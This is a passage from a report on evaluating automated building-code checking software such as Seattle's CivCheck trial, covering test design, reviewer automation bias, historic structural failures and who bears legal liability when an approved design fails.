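The city also treats a lack of feedback from reviewers as "implying agreement" with a check, but reviewers sometimes disagreed without sending feedback. They sent feedback on 86 of the 1,262 checks and none on the other 1,176. The comparison with final decisions found about 105 mismatches, so even if the feedback on all 86 checks was an objection, reviewers sent nothing about at least about 19 results that differed from their decisions. The real number is probably higher, because some feedback only asked for clarification.

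Reviewers have little reason to comment on a wrong result, because they have already finished the normal review, the software's result doesn't affect the permit, and commenting takes time. If a test counts silence as agreement, its results therefore tend to look better when reviewers are less attentive. Requiring reviewers to make a decision on every item before closing an application would fix this, but it would add more clicking.

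The comparison with final decisions doesn't depend on feedback, but it treats the reviewers' decisions as correct. If CivCheck flags a stair that is too steep and the reviewer approves it, the result counts as a false alarm, and if both miss the problem, it counts as agreement. The short ramp in the Target store would have appeared in Seattle's figures as an error by the software. After AutoCodes, it is hard to assume that all 24 false alarms were CivCheck's mistakes, or that the 1,157 agreements include no violations that both CivCheck and the reviewer missed.

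The reviewers finished their own review before they saw CivCheck's results, which is a strength of the test. But the report doesn't rule out that some of them then changed a decision because of those results, and any such change would raise their agreement with CivCheck.

CivCheck's employees also adjusted the checks during the trial to match the reviewers' interpretations more closely, and the city reports that the results improved. The 91.7% includes results from earlier, weaker settings, so the final version may be more accurate. But the vendor apparently tuned the checks on the same applications that count towards the score, so the final version may do worse on new ones. The city gives no separate figures for the beginning and end of the trial. Bellevue's replay of old permits may also have tested the checks on the applications used to tune them. Tuning checks to match reviewers also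 builds in any mistake that the reviewers make consistently.

### Where the 46 days come from

The city's main finding on time, that pre-screening could cut intake by up to 46 days, is an estimate. All the applications in the trial had gone through the ordinary process, so the city calculated how long they might have taken if the applicants had used CivCheck first. Scenario A uses the checks in the trial for intake, and for plan review it assumes CivCheck makes one zoning review and one structural review unnecessary. Scenario B assumes software handles every intake check and removes a whole cycle from plan review.

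| | Actual | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days in intake | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Average intake cycles | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Median days in plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Plan review correction cycles | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The 46-day saving comes from Scenario B, in which the software finds every problem with the documents, but in the trial it found 53%. Scenario A is closer to what the city tested and still saves 25.5 days. Both scenarios assume that applicants fix everything CivCheck finds, and neither counts the time applicants would spend on the pre-screening.

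Savings in plan review are smaller because an average of six teams work on an application in parallel, and a cycle ends only when the slowest team finishes. If CivCheck saves the zoning team two weeks but the drainage team is still working, the applicant waits just as long.

Even the 15 days in Scenario A may be optimistic, since a review becomes unnecessary only if the reviewer has nothing left to correct. CivCheck missed about 81 corrections in 57 applications. If those misses had fallen at random, only about a quarter of the applications would have had none. The others would still have needed at least one correction under the 67 rules that CivCheck covered, in addition to any under the rest of the code. The misses may instead have been concentrated in a few bad applications, which would leave more applications with none. The city could check this in its own records.

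### Testing with planted violations

A city can count the violations its software misses if it already knows where they are. Experts take a set of real drawings, correct any errors they find, and then introduce violations one at a time, keeping a list. They might narrow a door, delete a smoke alarm or move a wall too close to the boundary. The city can then compare the software's results with the list, so it doesn't have to assume that any reviewer's judgment is correct. SNACC and ARCHER were also tested against known answers, but SNACC on one building and ARCHER on ten rules. AEC-Bench contains planted errors too, but they are coordination errors, not code violations.

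The test drawings should be as untidy as the ones a city receives. Gautam and colleagues point out that many methods for reading floor plans have been tested on fairly clean data, while real drawings contain overlapping text, inconsistent symbols and incomplete labels. Seattle's use of real applications was a strength. The planted errors should also be realistic. Seattle's staff mentioned that they have years of largely unused correction letters, which record the mistakes applicants make. A test could put the same mistakes into other drawings.

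The set also needs compliant designs, or a program that rejects everything will get a perfect score.

The city can draw a stronger conclusion from a test with more planted violations. Suppose a tool catches all 300 of 300. A tool that misses 1% or more of violations would have at most about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing that, so the city can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. When a tool catches every planted violation, dividing 3 by the number planted approximates this upper limit.

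| Planted violations | Missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | about 10% |
| 300 | 0 | about 1% |
| 300 | 3 | about 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | about 0.1% |

Everett's planned test, with its 30 or so non-compliant or incomplete applications, belongs in the first row.

The calculation assumes that each violation is a separate trial. Planting the same narrow door 300 times would test only the check on door widths. But if the city spreads 300 violations evenly over 67 rules, each rule gets only four or five, which is enough to expose a check that never works but not one that fails a tenth of the time. A sensible city would plant more violations of the rules that protect life, such as those on escape windows and smoke alarms, and accept weaker evidence on the rest.

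### Testing one rule at a time

Developers can catch some mistakes with much less effort by testing each rule on a few small cases with known answers. Warren describes an English provision that corridors should preferably be 1.8 metres wide but may be as narrow as 1.2 metres if they have passing spaces 1.8 metres square. Warren wrote this in Solibri as two sets of nested conditions that were meant to be equivalent, but they gave different results because Solibri reported only the last condition passed. Diligent testing would have exposed the problem.

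A useful set for this rule might be a corridor 1.9 metres wide without passing spaces, one of 1.5 metres with them, one of 1.5 metres without them, and one of 1.1 metres with them. Only the first two should pass. The set should also include a corridor of exactly 1.2 metres with passing spaces, because errors are common at the limits. In Warren's wording, one version of the rule requires a width "greater than" 1.2 metres and the other "at least" 1.2 metres, so they would give different results for that corridor even if Solibri reported every condition.

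Many firms appear not to test their rules in this way. In Warren's survey of 92 people in the building industry, most had no system for validating new or altered rules, or only a voluntary one, and only a minority had formally trained staff to approve them. The sample was about 1% of the target population, and the answers date from around 2018, so the survey suggests that a lack of testing is common but can't show exactly how common.

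### Blind double review

A city can use planted violations to test how a tool handles known errors, but it also needs to know how the tool compares with its own reviewers on ordinary applications. To find out, it can have two reviewers check the same application without seeing each other's decisions or the software's. A third person then settles any differences by going back to the drawings and the code. The city learns how often two reviewers agree and gets a more reliable standard for judging the software.

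A study of medical triage shows how useful the first figure can be. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an AI agent that sorts readings from patients monitored at home. The AI gave the same answer as a human clinician in 62.1% of cases on average. Two clinicians agreed with each other in 59.7%, so no tool could have matched all of them. When the six clinicians graded 20 of their own earlier cases again, they repeated their first answer only 75.8% of the time, with individuals ranging from 55% to 95%.

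Seattle has no equivalent figure for how often its reviewers agree with each other. If two of them would agree on 99% of the checks, CivCheck's 91.7% is clearly worse than a colleague's rate, but if they would agree on only 90%, CivCheck agrees with a reviewer about as often as a colleague would. Agreement between reviewers should be far higher than in the medical study, because the checks have only two main outcomes and most items presumably pass. But the variation among the 13 AutoCodes offices suggests that it could still be well below 99%.

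Plain agreement is also high by chance when most items pass. If two reviewers each rejected a random 10% of items, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). A statistic called kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement on chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. CivCheck's 91.7% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.52 if the reviewers had found 150 violations and 0.80 if they had found 400.

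If the reviewers disagree too much, the test can't measure how well the software works. *VeeReview* (2026) set out to compare an automated tool that classifies proposed software changes with the judgement of several people. The researchers had decided in advance that agreement among the people, measured by kappa, had to reach 0.61, but it was only 0.154. They concluded that they could not blame the tool alone for its mismatches with the human labels. A city whose own reviewers disagreed this much would have to clarify its rules before testing any software on them.

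Double review can also give a rough estimate of how many violations both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 violations, the other finds 36, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 30 of the first one's 40, or 75%. If the second reviewer also found 75% of the violations the first one missed, then 36 is 75% of the total, and the total is 48. Together the reviewers found 46, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same things, as the AutoCodes reviewers all did with the ramp.

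All this takes a lot of reviewers' time, which cities are short of. A city could limit double review to a random sample of applications and have someone re-examine a random sample of the items the software passed, since any false passes will be among them. It should not show the vendor the planted violations, because the vendor could tune the tool to find them. Whenever the vendor adjusts a check or the city adopts a new edition of its code, staff can update the answers and run the same set again to see whether the tool still catches violations it caught before, such as a missing smoke alarm.

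## Do people catch what the software misses?

A city that has measured how many violations its software misses still has to find out how many of those its reviewers catch. Suppose a year's applications contain 100 violations. Reviewers working alone would miss 25 of them, and the software misses 40. If the reviewers keep checking everything as carefully as before, and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, about 10 violations get past both. If they look only at what the software flags, at least 40 get through, compared with 25 if the city had no software.

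To catch what the software misses, a reviewer has to notice that a warning is missing. A stair that the software wrongly passed looks like every other pass on the list of results, and a door that it never found isn't on the list. The reviewer also needs the time to go back to the drawings, the skill to see what is wrong, and the authority to overrule the result.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people in settings such as aviation overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. In plan review, a reviewer with this bias would miss violations that the software wrongly passed and demand unnecessary corrections in response to false alarms.

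Wrong advice from software is easier to study than problems it misses. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a measure of how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing a wrong one from the software. The measure leaves out problems that neither the person nor the software noticed, and those matter most in a building.

Some of the measured effects are large. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, when the AI's label was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and people recruited online 76% of the time. Participants who saw no AI advice made significantly fewer mistakes on those questions. Saarland University (2025) reported that programmers working with an AI assistant were more likely to accept suggestions uncritically than programmers working with another person.

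Experts doing their own jobs seem less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks like their real work. That is encouraging for plan review, but *Automation bias and system design* (Alberdi, Ayton and colleagues, 2005) found evidence of the bias among expert clinicians who used computer aids in cancer screening.

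### A trial with court files

There seems to be no published experiment on plan reviewers who see an AI tool's results before deciding. The closest is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). In a default judgment, a creditor wins because the person sued never responded. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files in the study averaged 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the requirements the researchers audited, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

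The team trained 66 law students and randomly gave some of them an LLM tool. For each requirement, the tool recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the relevant passages from the file. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to 10 minutes for each. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging requirements and took 26% less time on each.

The paper's detection rates also give the number of defects that each group caught:

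| Requirement | Defects | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 89 | 67 | 75 |

Students with the tool missed 14 defects, compared with 22 for students without it, and most of that improvement came from one requirement. Students with the tool caught most of the AI's mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation on an item that students without the tool had judged correctly.

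The trial may slightly overstate the tool's benefit. When time ran out, the website marked unfinished items as satisfied, which probably made the slower group miss more problems. A more important limit for plan review is that the team scored only the requirements on the list, so the results would not show whether the tool led students to ignore other problems in the file. Dates and addresses are also easier to verify than drawings, because a student can read the sentence the tool quotes. When a tool misses a door in a drawing, there is no quotation to check.

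### Engineers and a faulty simulation

The strongest experiment with practising engineers concerned a toy catapult. For *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* (2012), Savoie and Frey recruited 54 engineers, with a median of 12 years' experience, at Draper Laboratory, an American research and development company. Each engineer used a simulation to adjust seven features of the catapult so that the ball would land near a target. Savoie and Frey had secretly swapped the weights of the aluminium and magnesium arms, and told the engineers to treat the simulation as if a colleague had just given it to them.

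Half the engineers changed one feature at a time. The others followed a standard statistical plan in which any two runs differed in four features. When questioned afterwards, 14 of the 27 in the first group identified the faulty feature, compared with 1 of 27 in the second. An engineer who changes only the arm knows that a heavier arm should throw the ball less far. With four changes at once, the engineer would have to estimate and add up four effects to notice anything odd.

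Everyone in the experiment had to predict each result before seeing it, a step meant to counter automation bias. Almost half of the more successful group still missed the error. Knowledge of the physics helped, but the method of testing mattered more. The experiment covered only one mistake in one mechanical device, so it can't show how often structural engineers miss errors. But the result is a good reason to plant violations in test drawings one at a time, so that reviewers know which check should change from pass to fail.

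People do much better when someone asks them to look for errors. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students accepted 6 of the 76 wrong solutions (7.9%) and rejected 16 of the 76 correct ones (21.1%). Those who used AI more often tended to do worse, though the sample is small. The problems were short physics questions, whereas a reviewer may face a long list of passes with no hint that one is wrong.

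A class trial suggests that serious flaws can be the hardest to criticise. In *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026), 24 students took exams in which they solved some problems and criticised AI solutions to others. Critics scored higher than solvers on seven of the eight questions. On the other, where the instructor considered the AI solution fundamentally flawed, critics averaged 18 out of 25 and solvers 21. With only 12 students in each group, that difference could be chance.

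Engineers can be taught to catch errors. For *Blinded by the Byte*, Hanson interviewed 35 structural engineers about 71 errors and how they were found. Nearly a fifth were found only in the field, where errors cost the most to fix. Engineers found two-fifths using skills they had been taught. On a test of choosing the most reasonable of several answers, practitioners were correct almost twice as often as students. Students who took courses in evaluating results closed much of that gap.

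But teaching may not be enough if people stop practising. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Engineering judgement in the age of AI* warns that an engineer who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to spot a subtle error in an AI's design. New plan reviewers could have the same difficulty if they only see drawings that software has already screened.

### What Seattle's staff feared

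The City of Seattle reports that permit staff in a focus group, after trying CivCheck, worried that applicants might assume the checklist replaces the code and that reviewers might look only at the listed items. A house that passed all 67 of the trial's design checks could still have broken a rule on drainage or energy use, because the list left those rules to other teams.

The staff's solution was to present the list as a check on completeness and remind applicants that they remain responsible for meeting the whole code. They also preferred lists tailored to each project, since items that don't apply add bureaucracy. The city recommends staff training, along with sessions and web pages for applicants, to explain what a "pass" does and doesn't cover.

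One reviewer expected the tool to have the opposite effect, by handling common minor corrections and freeing time for complicated ones. The trial couldn't show which effect is stronger. Its reviewers saw CivCheck's results only after their own review, which protected them from automation bias, so they may have caught false passes that they would miss if they saw the results first.

### The Hartford roof

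Engineers have more experience with analysis programs, which calculate the forces and movements in a structure, than with code checkers. Analysis programs were behind the next two failures. But a code check on a beam's strength needs the force in the beam, so a wrong force can produce a false pass.

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow early on 17 January 1978, about six hours after 5,000 people had watched a basketball game beneath it. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, measuring 91 by 110 metres and resting on four pylons. According to UNC Charlotte, the total load at the time was less than the roof was designed to carry.

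A slender bar under compression can fail by bowing sideways, so engineers brace it. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* explains that diagonals braced the top bars inside the grid, but nothing kept the bars along the edges from bowing. The bars were also cross-shaped, and such bars bend and twist more easily than tubes. The American Society of Civil Engineers (2020) reports that some compressed bars in the top layer were overloaded by more than 800%. The computer analysis used a simplified model of the frame and missed these weak areas.

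A hand calculation of one edge bar would have exposed the problem, provided that the engineer asked what held the bar in place. The load at which a slender bar buckles is

P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the length between braces. The roof's modules were 9.14 metres long. If a designer counts on a brace halfway along a bar of that length and the brace doesn't work, L doubles and the bar can carry only a quarter of the expected load.

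During construction of the Hartford Civic Center, the inspection agency warned the engineers that the roof was sagging too much. The measured deflection was twice what their computer analysis had predicted. Brady, in *Computers and engineering failure*, notes that the problems began while the frame was still on the ground. Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, write that the warning was ignored and that overconfidence in the computer's results played a large part in the failure.

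### The Sleipner platform

Sleipner A was a Norwegian offshore gas platform with a concrete base made of 24 cells and four shafts. In August 1991 the base sank in a fjord before its deck was installed. Nobody was hurt, but the loss was about $700 million. By October, the owner, Statoil, had attributed the sinking to design errors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991).

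The engineers had used finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. Their model was too inaccurate around the tricells, the triangular spaces where the round cells meet, so the program underestimated the shear force there, which acts to slice a wall away from its support. The inquiry put the error at about 45%, according to NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation, while SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives 47%. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) also identifies an error in the layout of the reinforcing steel. The steel loops that should have resisted the shear stopped just below the point where the wall failed, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*.

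A later check could easily miss the error in the computed force, which was little more than half the true one. Someone who compared the steel with the computed force would not find the error unless they questioned the force itself.

They could have done so without a computer, and NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016) recommends estimating such forces by hand wherever possible. For example, a strip of wall one metre high might span 4 metres between its supports, with the sea pressing on one side (these are round numbers, not the platform's actual dimensions). At a depth of 65 metres, water exerts a pressure of about 0.65 meganewtons per square metre, so the force on the strip is 2.6 meganewtons. The wall is symmetrical, so each end carries half, or 1.3 meganewtons. A program that underestimated this by 45% would report about 0.7. An engineer with both figures would have had to explain the difference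 before anyone poured concrete.

*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* calls for more emphasis on basic structural mechanics in teaching and better coordination between the preliminary design and the full computer analysis.

### Errors reported to CROSS

Smaller errors of this kind still happen. CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a UK scheme, has collected confidential reports of safety concerns for over twenty years and published more than 1,000. Building Engineer's *Cross Report* describes one about a large house, where the designers mistakenly modelled a blockwork wall standing on a concrete slab as a concrete wall. A stiff concrete wall can span across a slab like a deep beam, so the model would have put too little load on the middle of the slab.

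The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we’re learning from CROSS* describes what appears to be the same case. The builders used less than half the reinforcement the slab needed, and it cracked and had to be strengthened. Nobody had checked the model, done a basic hand calculation or arranged an independent review, and no experienced engineer had overseen the final drawings.

In 2016 a building control officer noticed a recurring calculation mistake that was later traced to a flaw in the design software, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports*. The person who reported it was worried that the designers hadn't found it before submitting their work. The same collection includes an eight-storey building whose 3D model lacked several columns. In April 2026, CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* described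 a program whose database contained wrong data for a steel section, an error that could affect every design using that section.

CROSS does not appear to have published a report about an error by an AI tool. This is weak evidence about how often such errors happen, because CROSS relies on people noticing a problem and choosing to report it.

### Ways to organise the review

Reviewers can check a design themselves before they see the software's results. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which making people engage with a task first reduced over-reliance but took more effort. A city that buys software to save time gains little if reviewers do the whole review first. It could require them to check first only for rules that protect life, such as those on escape windows and fire separation, and show the software's results on yard sizes from the start.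 Extra thought doesn't fully solve the problem, though. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI-written plans and drafts, and participants were generally less accurate when the work contained planted errors.

Experiments and building failures both support independent checks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that the most effective measures against automation bias encourage people to verify the results independently. The second check also has to use different information. Loading the Hartford model into another program will repeat the error about the missing braces, but a hand calculation from the drawings or a measurement on site could reveal it.

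How a tool presents its results affects how well people check them. Explanations can make people rely on AI more whether or not it is right, but Worledge and colleagues cite research in which verifiable evidence reduced over-reliance. For a door, the tool should highlight the opening on the plan and its row in the door schedule so that the reviewer can compare them. The tool should also make it easy to disagree. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort. If accepting a pass takes one click and rejecting it requires a written comment, reviewers will probably accept too many passes.

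A city can also give a rotating share of applications a full review without the software. Nobody seems to have tested this in plan review, but it would keep reviewers in practice and expose problems missing from the tool's list. If reviewers fully examined 50 applications chosen at random from 1,000, and the software overlooked the same problem in 10% of applications, the sample would almost certainly include an affected application (1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%). If the problem affected only 1% of applications, the chance would be about 39%. Reviewers would still have to recognise the problem. Managers would also have to set aside time for these reviews. If they use every hour saved to increase the caseload, plan reviewers could end up as rushed as the court's staff.

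Finally, the report can list what the software did not check. This addresses the fears of Seattle's staff, though there seems to be no experiment on whether reviewers act on such lists. Reviewers would soon stop reading a long disclaimer that was the same on every application. A short list specific to the project, such as "roof beams: not checked; door 12: no fire rating found", gives them somewhere to start.

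## Who answers when an approved design fails?

A building can injure someone even though the designer, the software and the reviewer all accepted its design. A licensing board may then take away a professional's licence, and a court may order one or more parties to pay compensation. Those who may be held responsible are the engineer or architect of record, the authority that issued the permit, the owner, the contractor and the software company. Most of their duties are much older than automated checking, and a 1981 hotel disaster is still one of the clearest illustrations of what a professional seal means.

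### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The hotel had been open for about a year. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor walkway.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) traced the failure to the connections between the walkways and the steel rods that held them up. In the plans that the city's codes office approved, six rods ran from the roof down through both walkways. At each level, a nut on the rod supported a hollow steel beam under the walkway. During construction, the steel fabricator split each rod in two in its shop drawings, the detailed drawings from which a workshop makes the parts. One set of rods ran from the roof to the fourth-floor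 beams, and a second set hung the lower walkway from those same beams.

If each walkway puts a load P on each of its connections, then with continuous rods the nut under the fourth-floor beam carries P, because the lower walkway's load goes up the rod to the roof. With split rods, the lower walkway hangs from the upper one, so the same nut carries 2P. The upper rod carries 2P in both arrangements, so checking only the rods would have shown no difference.

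Even before the change, the connection had only about 60% of the capacity that the city's code required. Doubling the load reduced that to about 30%. Using a television crew's videotape, the Bureau estimated that 63 people were on the two walkways when they fell, and it calculated that the load on the connection was then at most 31% of the required capacity. With the original rods, the walkways would have held the crowd that evening.

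The city had therefore approved a serious violation, and the fabricator's change made it worse. Stamps on the shop drawings indicate that the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all reviewed them. A program run before the city issued the permit could have caught the weak connection only if it included a check for that kind of connection. It could not have caught the split rods, because nobody had drawn them yet.

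In *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the state licensing board's decision to revoke the certificates of the two engineers and their firm, G.C.E. International. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, an employee, ran the project from day to day. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found Duncan grossly negligent in preparing the drawing of the connection and in failing to review the shop drawings. It also found that he had assured the architects that the new connection was safe without doing the calculations. It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's errors because Gillum had sealed the drawings, and grossly negligent for sealing them without making sure that anyone had reviewed them.

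Duncan testified that he had expected the fabricator to design the connection, which was a common arrangement. But the final drawings left out loads that had appeared on earlier sketches, and the fabricator assumed the connection had already been designed. Rechtien (2014), an engineer and lawyer, explains in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* that the court rejected custom as a defence. Under Missouri's statute, Gillum's seal made him responsible for the connections "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". On that reasoning, an engineer in Missouri could not escape responsibility by showing that engineers normally leave such checks to a program.

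The firm's own policies called for a detailed check of connections like this one, and the court also treated the missing check as evidence of negligence. A firm could be in the same position if its policy is to review every manual check result and its logs show that nobody opened them.

The engineers argued that the board could not discipline them over the rods because the rods had not failed, but the court ruled that causation is irrelevant in a disciplinary case. Victims who sue for damages do have to prove causation. Courts awarded them about $140 million, according to Engineers Ireland's *Understanding the tragic Hyatt Regency walkway collapse*. Injured people in other Missouri cases have since cited the licensing ruling to argue that an engineer's seal by itself creates a duty to them, according to the legal handbook *Alternate Theories of Liability*. That argument is harder to win than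 a claim that the engineer's work was careless.

### Professional rules on AI

American professional bodies have mostly applied this principle to AI unchanged. The American Society of Civil Engineers holds in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that engineers must keep responsibility for their projects because AI "cannot be held accountable". The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors describes AI software as a tool that state law does not directly ban.

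The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) rules on invented cases. In case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer uses AI to draft a groundwater report and a set of design plans. The engineer checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

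The board objected that the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge", not that the engineer had used AI for the plans. NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement from conception to completion. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them does not meet the definition. The board compares good use of AI to supervising an intern, where the engineer sets the constraints, questions the proposals and understands the result before accepting it.

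Responsible charge is a stricter standard than passing a check. If an AI tool draws a building's frame and a program finds no violations, an engineer who then looks over the drawings has only reviewed a finished design. Agents that redesign a frame until it passes raise the same problem. An engineer who chooses the structural system, sets the loads and examines the alternatives the agent rejected may well be in responsible charge, but one who opens only the final file probably is not.

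The board also faulted the engineer for uploading the client's private information to the AI tool without permission. It considered that this amounted to making the information public. An architect who uploads a client's unpublished drawings to a checking service could be making the same mistake, depending on the service's terms. The board found that engineers do not have to tell a client they used AI unless the contract requires it, but it encourages them to do so when AI had a large part in the work.

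These rulings concern professional ethics, and a state licensing board applies its own statutes. They cover the engineer who uses the tool, not the people who build it. In a separate position statement, NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. For a code checker, that might mean having a qualified person at the company sign off each interpretation of a clause, as named officials did in Singapore's old clause documents.

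### The authority that issued the permit

Under the International Building Code, a permit does not allow the designer or owner to violate the code, and the building official can still require corrections after issuing one. A pass from a pre-screening tool carries even less weight because it is not an official decision.

Whether an injured person or a buyer can sue the building authority depends on where the building is. American states usually protect their cities. California's Government Code, with limited exceptions, protects public bodies from liability for issuing permits and for careless inspections of property they don't own. Washington's Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Stevens County* (1988) that building officials generally owe their duty to the public as a whole, not to individual buyers. A Washington city that relies on a faulty tool is therefore less exposed to lawsuits than a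 designer who relies on the same tool.

English law protects councils from claims for financial loss. In *Murphy v Brentwood* (1991), a council had sent the plans for a house's concrete foundation to consulting engineers, who wrongly recommended approval. The foundation cracked, and the owner sold the house for £35,000 less than its value in good condition. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the council did not owe the owner a duty to prevent that loss. It left open whether a council could be liable if a careless approval led to an injury. It also did not need to decide whether a council that hires a competent outside checker has done enough, a question that matters to councils relying on a software company.

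Canada's Supreme Court went the other way in *Kamloops v Nielsen* (1984). The city's inspector found that a house's foundations did not follow the approved plans and ordered work to stop, but the city did not pursue the matter. The house belonged to a city councillor, whose son was building it. A later buyer discovered the damage, and the courts held the city a quarter responsible. Canadian courts distinguish broad policy decisions, which they leave to elected governments, from the way officials carry them out. A city's decision to use software for simple houses so that reviewers have time for complicated ones might count as policy, but ignoring a failure that the software reported would not.

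New Zealand's courts also allow such claims. In *Invercargill v Hamlin* (1996), an inspector had approved foundations that were too shallow, and the owner sued many years later. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, upheld the award against the council. It accepted that New Zealand's courts could depart from *Murphy* because homeowners there had long relied on council inspections. Owners can therefore sue a council over a false pass that damages a building, but people injured by one usually can't, because New Zealand compensates accident victims through a public scheme and bars most lawsuits for the same harm.

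### Owners and contractors

Since the Grenfell fire, the United Kingdom has put more responsibility on those who commission, build and own buildings. Under the Building Safety Act 2022 and the regulations that followed it, clients in England must allow enough time and resources for the work to comply with building regulations, and designers and contractors must each make sure that their own work complies. A contractor who builds exactly what an approved drawing shows may still break that duty if the drawing contains an obvious violation.

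The strictest rules apply to "higher-risk" buildings, generally those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes. A national regulator must approve the design before construction starts, any major change during construction, and the finished building before people move in. A change like the split rods in Kansas City would need approval in such a building, but the definition excludes hotels. Once people live in a higher-risk building, the owner or another "accountable person" must assess and manage the risks of fire spread and structural failure.

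The Act also extended the time owners have to sue over homes that are unfit to live in, to 15 years for homes finished after the change and 30 for those finished before it. In *URS v BDW* (2025), a developer had found faults in its engineers' structural designs and paid to repair tower blocks it no longer owned. The UK Supreme Court held that the engineers owed their statutory duty to the developer as well as the residents. Engineers may therefore have to explain a design, and any automated check they relied on, more than a decade after sealing it.

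### What the software company owes

The software company's first protection is its contract. Suppliers of professional software commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer has paid and make the customer responsible for checking the results. In 2000 Washington State's Supreme Court enforced such a liability limit in a case about construction bidding software. The contractor M. A. Mortenson had used a Timberline program to prepare a bid for hospital work in Seattle, and a fault in the program made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Under the licence, Mortenson could recover only the price of the software.

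A clause like that binds the customer but doesn't normally bind a tenant who never agreed to it, so an injured tenant can still sue the company for negligence. The tenant has to prove the company was careless, for example by showing that it never tested a rule on known violations, or that customers had reported the same false pass and it did nothing. The company will probably answer that the tool only advises and that a licensed professional was supposed to check the result. Cyrus Symoom, whose company owns CivCheck, already describes the planner's role in those terms.

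Under product liability law, the tenant would not have to prove carelessness, because the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the maker took reasonable care. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled that question by legislation.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or as an online service. This covers hand-written rule engines as well as AI. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A checker on sale by then stays under the 1985 rules unless an update changes it so much that it counts as a new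 product.

The directive covers only movable things, so buildings are not products under it. A guard rail remains a product after it is fixed to a staircase, and a digital file that controls the machine cutting its bars is also a product. An ordinary building model probably isn't a product. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a paid checker is liable for its defects.

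A city could take on a manufacturer's liability without meaning to. The directive treats anyone who presents themselves as a product's maker, by putting their own name on it, like the company that built it. Los Angeles County now offers Archistar's tool as "PreCheck". If a European city did something similar, an injured person might argue that it was liable as the manufacturer, although the city could reply that it was not engaged in commercial activity.

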